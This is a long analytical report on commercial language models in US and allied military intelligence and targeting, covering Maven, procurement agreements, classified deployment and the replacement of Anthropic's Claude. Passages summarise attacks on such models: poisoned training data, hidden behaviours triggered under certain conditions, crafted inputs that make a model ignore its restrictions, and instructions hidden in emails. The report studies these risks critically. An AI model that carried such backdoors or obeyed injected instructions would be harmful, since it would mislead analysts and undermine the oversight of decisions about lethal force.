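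This is a serious privacy concern, but a weaker reason to remove a model from Maven. Most of the personal information in a targeting system probably comes from intercepts, surveillance and other feeds, and would still be there without a commercial model. An armed force that has its own intercepts also has little need to extract names from Claude. The concern is a stronger reason to restrict what goes into commercial models, which Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend.

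On reliability, they argue that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and that nobody has shown, by testing specific, falsifiable claims, that these models are fit for military use. They cite the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy as a precedent for error-prone predictions from personal data contributing to many civilian deaths, but acknowledge that these systems are not foundation models.

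The call for specific tests is well founded, since the radar tests showed that even specially trained models can lose much of their accuracy against new backgrounds. But the claim about training data is too sweeping, because general models often partly succeed on unfamiliar material. Maven's detectors also got worse in new conditions, although developers had trained them for military work. Unreliability is a reason to test any model before it supports targeting, whoever built it.

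The last premise is that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack. Someone can plant misleading material on websites that developers are likely to use for training, or hide a behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. Workers who label data or rate answers can damage a model, by accident or on purpose. Carefully worded inputs can make a finished model ignore its restrictions or give wrong answers. Military buyers usually can't trace all the data and labour that went into a commercial model, although military systems normally require such records. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore doubt that further training or added safeguards can make these models secure.

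Hidden behaviour is the best argument for separation, because it might never appear in testing and the buyer cannot fix it by checking answers more carefully. The paper uses research on other models to show that such an attack is possible, but it cites none on a military system in use, so the size of the risk is unknown. Separation would not remove the risk entirely, because an enemy can also plant false documents or social media posts that even a model built only for the military might later read.

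Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. They therefore ask governments to assess whether such models can be built without commercial components and whether they would be more accurate. The earlier results with military fine-tuning give some reason to doubt that they would be. A force that gave up the leading commercial models could lose accuracy as well as time, and would have to weigh those losses against better control over where its model came from.

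### Whether human review is enough

The usual reply is that people check the software's output. The US military says that commanders always make the final decision, and CSIS notes that analysts are still responsible for checking what the detectors find. People also made terrible mistakes before this software existed. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

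Older failures are a fair objection to comparing AI with perfect human judgement, but they don't show that a faster system is safer. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. The crew of the *Vincennes* was overwhelmed, which is also a warning about giving people more to decide in less time.

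The analysts in Somalia rejected Maven's first detectors outright, which is evidence that people do not always defer to a machine. But those detectors failed obviously, with boxes flickering all over the screen, and an error in a well-written summary is much harder to notice.

People can also trust a simple device too much. Manson told Hendrix about an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001 that was called in using a device with no AI. Its battery had run out, and when it came back on, it had reset the target's coordinates to its own location. The new coordinates presumably looked as valid as any others, and the missile hit the Americans who were using the device.

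Several observers think the pace of current operations makes proper checks harder. According to GZERO Media, Manson says the ability to verify information is eroding as the process speeds up. Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, as saying that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. These are informed judgements and don't measure how often reviewers accept a wrong suggestion.

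A second look also adds less protection if the reviewer depends on the same information as the model. Suppose an old database entry lists a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a school. If a language model repeats the entry in its summary, an analyst who checks the summary against the database will find that they agree. The analyst would need a recent image or another independent source to discover the error. Reviewers therefore need time to check other sources, and the system has to show them how old each piece of information is and where it came from.

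The military could measure much of this itself. People involved with Maven told Manson that it tags every piece of data, which should make it possible to trace how a decision was made. The military could use those records to check how long reviewers spent on each target, how many sources they opened and how often they overruled a suggestion. Lewis argues that forces also have to assess the effects of their strikes, or they cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. Lewis added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

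An exercise could test how much reviewers defer to the model by mixing known errors into the candidate targets. If reviewers caught all of about 60 errors, the Army could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in twenty under the same conditions. The 18th Airborne Corps was already developing Maven in 90-day cycles timed to its exercises, so the test need not cause much delay. It would have to run at the pace of a real campaign, because reviewers with two minutes per target may catch errors they would miss in 45 seconds.

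## How defence ministries buy commercial models

A defence ministry can buy a foundation model directly from its developer or get one inside software it already uses. Claude reached Maven the second way. Palantir was already approved for classified work, and Anthropic's technology spread through the Pentagon because Anthropic agreed to integrate it with Palantir's, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Buying directly requires a new contract, and defence software contracts often take years. To avoid that delay, the Pentagon has used a type of agreement meant for prototypes, which leaves most decisions about the product until after signing.

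### Prototype agreements

The US government normally buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets detailed rules for writing requirements, comparing bids and checking a supplier's costs. Congress also lets the Pentagon use "other transactions", which are neither ordinary contracts nor grants. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes a prototype other transaction agreement as a legally binding way to fund new technology without all the regulations of a traditional contract. The Pentagon and the supplier can negotiate most of the terms much as two companies would.

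HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database record of OpenAI's agreement, lists the agreement as exempt from federal cost accounting standards. These standards set out how a contractor must record its costs, and a company that sells mainly to the public might not keep its accounts that way.

For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. The decision-makers saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They preferred flexible, negotiable agreements that were quick to sign. Because all of them were actual or potential suppliers, their answers are better evidence of what attracts suppliers than of what gets the military a good product.

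A prototype agreement can also speed up the next purchase. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the law lets it give the same company a production contract without another competition. A small early award can therefore give a company a large advantage over later rivals. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed, and in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

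Choosing a supplier can be quick too. In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited companies to propose military uses for the most advanced general models, starting with a five-minute video. The call, *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, opened for videos on 1 May. CDAO planned to make the first awards that month and had about $50 million to spend that fiscal year. The call was part of Tradewinds, an online marketplace where companies become eligible for contracts if their pitches pass review.

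Tradewinds reported that its average lead time to a contract was 51 days in 2024. Agencies usually start counting when they ask for offers, so the figure probably leaves out time spent working out what they needed. The Defense Intelligence Agency posted a similar call for AI prototypes on 7 April 2025 and wanted full proposals by 23 May, 46 days later, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA issues CSO call for AI/ML Task Force SABRE*.

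These agreements are less visible to the public than ordinary contracts. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending, the US government's spending website.

### The agreements of 2025

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and on 14 July it announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The July notices, published in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (Department of War, 2025), each describe the work in one sentence, as developing prototype AI for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) One of the recipients, AIQ Phase LLC, is almost certainly xAI's contracting company, because the CDAO (2025) named only four suppliers that day and the notices account for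 the other three.

The $200 million is a ceiling. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of the maximum. By the end of March 2026, HigherGov listed a total of $1,999,999 for OpenAI, one dollar more. Payments for later work may be recorded elsewhere, but the ceiling is a poor guide to how much work the Pentagon had ordered.

The notices gave an expected completion date of July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this short schedule with the Pentagon's other large IT contracts, some of which run for a decade. The agreements now run past that date. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows it running until 14 July 2027. The Pentagon extended OpenAI's by a year, to June 2027.

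None of the notices specifies a finished product. CDAO wanted "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal, and OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined". This vagueness makes an agreement faster to sign, because the two sides can postpone the difficult questions of what the model must do and how well. The Pentagon did not say which missions it had in mind, but Albon (2025) notes in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that it had previously named intelligence analysis as an area where it wanted AI.

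By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under this programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. The other three companies' models were not yet in use on classified systems about eight months after the last award.

The speed of the awards drew criticism. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, a defence official declined to say whether anyone had tested the four companies' models for military use before the awards, and said the Pentagon would assess their risks during the prototype work. Heidy Khlaaf, lead author of the earlier argument for keeping commercial models out of military systems, said proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards did, and pointed out that the Pentagon had recently cut its office for operational testing in half.

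Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, was happy for staff to experiment with the models. Before anyone relied on one in an operation, he wanted the companies to share their test results and the government to run its own tests. That seems a reasonable standard for a prototype agreement, whose purpose is to find out what works. The standard depends on the Pentagon keeping experiments separate from operations, but these prototypes later became the basis for tools on its classified networks.

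How well the Pentagon can test the models also depends on what it bought. Shanahan said the government could do much more with the models' parameters than with access alone. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share parameters, so its customers can judge its models only by their answers.

### What the released contracts contain

In September 2026 The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which gives details from more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The deals it describes involve much more than selling software.

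Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" (test questions or examples based on military work). In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, what other customers do with them and what future models may be able to do. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings take place in classified settings.

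The test data may be the most useful part of this exchange for intelligence work, because a developer that has never handled classified imagery or reporting cannot know where its model fails on such material. But a test loses its value if the developer trains on it, even indirectly, by trying one version after another until the score goes up. The Pentagon would need to keep a second set of examples that no supplier has seen, and The Intercept's account does not mention one.

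The contracts also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean rewriting instructions after each trial, adding retrieval, or training the model further. Anthropic was more specific in its announcement, promising "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". If the company used intelligence material for this, it would have access to labelled examples that university researchers lack. No published result shows how much the fine-tuning improved Claude's answers, or whether any of it used classified data.

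An amendment of 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI post engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. The engineers are to help government staff install and use the model. Sending someone to work beside the analysts also helped improve Maven's first detectors in Somalia. An engineer on site can see which answers the analysts ignore, and may be able to correct an instruction the same day instead of waiting for the next contract review. The arrangement also makes it harder for a company to distance itself from the military's use of its model. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies machine learning and war at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance and targeting.

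The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. Developers know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, so their forecasts are useful, but it is much harder to defend using them to decide whether to buy the same developers' products.

The government blacked out much of the rest. Later versions of the contracts add new deliverables, but the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The amendment of 27 February has a section on "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

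Another hidden passage has the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the text under this heading is legible in a version from earlier that month, and that it includes a request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI and the Pentagon say was only in a draft. That version refers to "national security problem sets" without explaining what they are. Outsiders therefore know that the Pentagon paid for testing and refinement, but not which tasks the models had to do or what error rate would count as success.

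### The January 2026 strategy

While the prototype work was under way, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also made this ability "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

The target favours suppliers that can keep delivering new versions over those that offer one thoroughly tested product. This is reasonable because a general model can overtake a specially trained one within months, as Llama 3 overtook the Army's TRACLM on questions from officers' courses. But newer models can be worse at particular tasks, as GPT-5.4 was at naming types of military site. A unit that had to switch within 30 days would need its own labelled test images ready before the new model came out.

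The strategy puts no such condition on the 30 days. It calls for removing obstacles in contracting, testing and certification, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models do not reliably do what people intend. Hegseth offers no evidence for this judgement, which may hold for a tool that drafts routine letters but not for one that ranks targets.

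Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so the risk is that funding will depend mostly on the number of users.

The strategy's rules on data could do more for adaptation than the faster contracts. Anyone in the department who refuses CDAO's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days, and the official in charge of intelligence had 30 days to set up similar access to intelligence data. For radar images, a shortage of labelled data was a bigger obstacle than computing. If the rules work, they could shorten the search for examples of all but the rarest targets.

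Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, the department's AI contracts were to include standard terms allowing "any lawful use". Defense One (2026) takes this to mean that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to the use of force in general. Standard terms save buyers negotiating time with suppliers that accept them. Anthropic did not accept them without added prohibitions, and its talks about classified networks collapsed.

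### Agreements for classified networks

On 6 and 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed amendments to its 2025 agreement. The second allowed the military to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff on the afternoon of 27 February that a deal was emerging, and announced it a few hours later. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

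OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to some stated limits. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and does not install them on equipment in the field. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances support the work. The military therefore depends on the supplier's continuing service, whereas an ordinary software purchase often ends with delivery.

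The terms kept changing after the announcement. On 2 March OpenAI published new language on surveillance. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the revised agreement had not been formally signed. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. If this applies to all of them, it also excludes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military. Intelligence staff in the combatant commands could presumably use the models, because they do not work for a separate agency.

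On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The agreements are meant to support intelligence, warfighting and administration, but the release does not say whether the intelligence agencies are included.

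The list includes OpenAI and Google, which develop leading models, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which mainly provide the computers and cloud services that models run on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With several suppliers, the military can compare models on the same task and is less exposed if one company withdraws. But it also has to test more models, and a prompt or retrieval system that works well with one may need changes for another.

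*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon signed with the first seven companies that Friday, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight already had contracts while others were still working out the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not give prices or say when analysts would get the models.

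### NATO and France

NATO bought a version of Maven, a complete software system that includes language models, to support intelligence and targeting at its operational command. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history.

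In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst named Sylvia called six months "insane by defence standards". Sylvia said that buying, certifying and deploying defence software normally takes years, and that the software is usually out of date by then.

NATO saved time by buying an existing product, Maven, and considering only one supplier. A NATO representative told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Its use there made a long trial less necessary, but without competing bids NATO was less able to find out whether another system was cheaper or more accurate.

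France chose a domestic developer, Mistral AI. In March 2025 the Ministère des Armées announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a memorandum with the company as a step towards closer cooperation. The ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement on 16 December and made it public on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition.

The framework agreement lets France's armed forces and several related bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, use Mistral's models, software and services (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure. This gives the ministry more control over its data than a supplier's cloud would, but the ministry also has to provide the computers and the staff to run them.

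The cooperation covers research on adapting models as well as their supply. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint work on multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, and on models built into equipment. Both could help with imagery, but Mistral has published no results on military images from this work.

### How long the purchases took

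The table shows the earliest known step in each purchase and the date of signature or award.

| Purchase | Earliest known step | Signed or awarded | Announced | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Maven | Requirement set out, about September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 6 months |
| OpenAI, prototype agreement | Not published | 16 June 2025 | 16 June 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI, prototype agreements | Not published | Mid-July 2025 | 14 July 2025 | Unknown |
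| France, Mistral | Memorandum, by early March 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | About 9 months |
| OpenAI, extension to classified networks | Prototype agreement, 16 June 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | About 8 months |
| Eight companies, classified networks | Not published | Some by 1 May 2026, others still negotiating | 1 May 2026 | Unknown |

The times are only roughly comparable, because NATO's is counted from a stated requirement and France's from a memorandum that the two sides must already have discussed. France's framework also covers many organisations and possible uses, so a particular unit may still have to place an order and wait for it.

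The official notices do not show whether the four prototype agreements came from CDAO's call for video pitches. If they did, OpenAI's came 46 days after the call opened and the other three about 75 days after. That would be faster than either European purchase, but the agreements bought much less. NATO got a working system that it expected to start using within 30 days of the announcement, roughly eight months after setting out its requirement. OpenAI also took about eight months to get from its first agreement to one that covered classified networks.

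Some of that delay was OpenAI's choice, which a faster type of contract would not have changed. The company said it had not sought classified work earlier because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready.

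## Getting a model onto classified networks, and replacing it

A contract gives a force the right to use a model, but analysts cannot give the model military data until an official has approved the system it runs in. US agencies call this approval an authorization to operate. The team in charge of the system documents what data it will hold, who can use it, how it records their activity and how the team will fix security flaws. Assessors test these protections, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment covers security risks, such as an outsider stealing data or shutting the system down, but not the model's accuracy at tasks such as telling a missile site from a quarry.

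The approval covers the servers and surrounding software as well as the model, so a supplier can save time by installing its model on a system that is already approved. Assessors can then concentrate on what is new. Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

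The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by how sensitive their data is. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains the top three. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data and covers sensitive material that the government does not release. Level 6 is for classified data up to secret, and Level 7 is for top-secret and other highly sensitive information. A model approved at one level needs separate approval for the next. When eight companies agreed in May 2026 to provide AI at Levels 6 and 7, DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had permission to run there.

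### Moving a model out of the public cloud

A civilian's question to ChatGPT travels over the internet to servers that the supplier owns or rents. Secret and top-secret networks have no ordinary internet connection, because it could leak data or let attackers in. The supplier therefore has to install a copy of the model, and the software that runs it, on servers inside an isolated cloud.

Models take longer to update in an isolated cloud because somebody has to bring each new version across the boundary, scan it for malicious code, install it and check that existing tools still work. In a public cloud, a supplier can switch every customer to a new model overnight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expects Anthropic's rivals to match its best models every month or two, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). If four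 suppliers each released a model every two months, the Pentagon would have 24 a year to test and install.

Computing capacity is also harder to expand on an isolated network. If analysts who normally ask one question an hour ask one a minute in a crisis, the load rises 60-fold. A public cloud may be able to shift chips from other customers, but an isolated cloud has only the chips already inside it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so it needs eight 141-gigabyte chips just to hold it. A force running the old and new models side by side during a change needs room for both.

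The model also needs connections to data. An isolated model cannot search the web, and it cannot read a database just because both are on the same network. Someone has to build each connection and its access controls. Palantir had already done much of this work for Maven, so a new model in Maven could use the connections built for the old one.

### Delays on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, gives a rough measure of how long installation takes. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

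Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved "after months of security testing". Two of the best-known commercial models took nearly nine months longer than Gemini to reach the same portal, even though the portal handles only unclassified data. Some of that time may have been spent on negotiation and installation, but the Pentagon has not said how much.

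Updates also took time. The Pentagon added Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to the portal in late April 2026 (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Google had released Gemini 3 Flash to the public about four months earlier, in December 2025. Hegseth's January strategy called for deploying new models within 30 days of release.

The Pentagon said that by May more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and written "tens of millions" of prompts. That is 15 to 70 prompts per person over five months, or at most about three a week. Many users had evidently tried the portal without making it part of their daily work.

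One likely reason is that the portal's models can do less than the same companies' public products. ChatGPT launched there with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and officials said other features would come later. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to GenAI.mil, who said in September that a personal Claude subscription let them do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official said the portal had no programming access, which would let other software send requests to the model, and that they could not build agents or use the portal from inside an email inbox.

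The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different tools. The complaint about agents conflicts with the Pentagon's claim in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the portal. Both may be right if the Pentagon was counting assistants that work only inside the portal, while the official wanted agents that could act in other programs. Access may also differ between users.

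Some of these limits probably protect the network. A model connected to an inbox would process messages from strangers, who could hide instructions in them. Because of the limits, though, the date a model becomes available is a poor guide to when people can use it fully.

### Removing Claude

In February 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their military use. Because the order had a known date and was unrelated to how well Claude worked, it is close to a natural experiment in how quickly a large military can change suppliers. Of the four models planned for GenAI.mil, only Claude was also part of the Pentagon's classified work at the time.

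Before the order, one official told Axios for *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle." The Pentagon gave itself six months, until 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense reported that a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, about a month later than the original.

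The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News, and required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions for critical activities with "no viable alternative", as Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

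The change began slowly. On 12 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products were still integrated with Anthropic's and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Five days later, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, estimated it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

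Users were unhappy with the order. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), an IT contractor said career IT staff hated it because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Software developers had also lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another senior official sympathised with them but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

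On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven's move took no more than about four and a half months from the original order. It probably took at least three months, because in late May The Star still described the military as heavily reliant on Claude in Maven.

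After the deadline, on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said "It's already been replaced" and that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar is well placed to know what runs in Maven but has a commercial interest in showing that customers can change models easily. Palantir also knows less about systems that other companies run. It is not publicly known what made up the last 10%, or whether any unit still has an exemption.

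The table compares what people predicted in March with what officials later reported.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to move operations in Iran | more than a month | Stanley's estimate, 17 March |
| Recertifying systems that used Claude | months | a contractor's estimate, March |
| Certifying a replacement for an existing system | 12 to 18 months | estimate by Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, a government contractor, March |
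| Moving Maven | about four and a half months at most | inferred from Michael's statement, September |
| Moving about 90% of classified work | just over six months | Michael's statement, September |

The change went much faster than the longest estimate, but Saunders may still be right about ordinary replacements. In this case, the Pentagon was using the software in a war, its leaders had ordered the change, and rival suppliers were already negotiating to get onto classified networks. It is not publicly known whether the waiver board from the January strategy lifted any requirements for the replacements.

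A higher security level did not necessarily mean a longer wait. Michael said in September that people using Maven had tried ChatGPT and Grok. If either was among the models that replaced Claude months earlier, it was running on classified networks before it reached GenAI.mil, where most of the work is routine. A mission that matters to senior leaders and already has an approved platform may get a model sooner than an office handling less sensitive data.

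### Quality after the switch

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. These comments are the most specific public evidence about quality after the switch, but they come from the official who was defending the switch. Users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to keep updating a model it was removing. If so, their preference is better evidence for using a newer model than for changing suppliers.

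Speed is also a limited measure, because a faster model can be less consistent. In March, a contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The Pentagon could easily measure consistency by asking each model the same questions several times and counting how often the answers changed.

From the beginning of March, the Pentagon had 25 heavy users of its AI tools, spread across five regional commands, compare models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told The Star that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's models but objected less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not share scores or rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

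Twenty-five people can spot serious problems, but their preferences are weak evidence of small differences between models. If each person chose between two models, at least 18 would have to prefer the same one before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a unanimous vote would show only which model users like, and they may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

A better comparison would test Claude and its replacements on the same past questions with known answers. About 700 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. The Pentagon would have had to test Claude, or at least save its answers, before removing it.

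In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They also wrote that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but the news reports they link to for this are from March, too early to contradict what Michael and Sankar said in the autumn about how much had moved. Their doubt about the replacement's quality is justified, because neither Michael nor Sankar gave any measurements.

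### Security, old systems and the model

Security accounts for much of the wait before a new model can start work. It is why ChatGPT went through months of testing before it reached GenAI.mil, and why contractors expected replacing Claude to take so long. Later models may have an easier path, because assessors have less to examine if the hosting cloud and the rules for using a language model already exist. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic "paved the way" for other companies by reaching classified networks first.

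Older systems and data cause a separate delay that continues after approval. The Pentagon had to find Claude before removing it, so it ordered contractors to report where they relied on Anthropic's products. Maven contained many instructions and automated workflows that Palantir or its customers had built with Claude Code, and a person familiar with the matter said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The official who needed four hours for 20 minutes' work also complained mainly about missing connections, which security rules may partly explain.

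The model itself seems to have caused less delay, but it did add work. In the Pentagon's comparison, models responded differently to the same instructions, and testers got better results by rewriting the instructions for each one. Rewriting instructions is easy for a person in a chat window, who can see a poor answer and try again, but harder in an automated workflow, where each step depends on the last. If a new model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole workflow succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone has to find the weak steps and test the workflow again.

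Some of the delay in removing Claude came from deliberate choices that better technology would not have prevented. A technologist at the Pentagon told Air Force Times that staff there were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to a new supplier or keep the ability to switch back to Claude quickly.

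The Pentagon has since made it easier to change models. According to Sankar, application developers can now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

This flexibility depends on Palantir, which owns Maven and licenses it to the military. Claude was replaceable because Palantir's software holds the connections to data, so replacing Palantir would probably take much longer than replacing a model. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain such data systems itself, though they accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. It would probably delay some new tools, but it would let the Pentagon change platforms without starting again.

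## Company usage policies and contract limits

The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic would not drop two limits from its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its model. Most developers publish such rules, and some write further limits into individual contracts. A limit slows a military user only if the rules clearly forbid the use, the supplier can see it, and the supplier is able and willing to cut off service. The customer must also have no substitute ready, because the delay lasts only until another model is running.

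Refusing to sell a model is simpler than monitoring how a customer uses it. OpenAI refused to install its model for Israel's Unit 8200, which trained its own instead, though the unit also needed a model that understood spoken Arabic.

### How the companies loosened their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept. In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google pledged to stay out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Over about 13 months starting in January 2024, both companies dropped these rules, and Meta made an exception to a similar one.

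| Company | Date of change | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons |
| Meta | 4 November 2024 | No use of Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage | The same, with an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
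| Google | 4 February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | A general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

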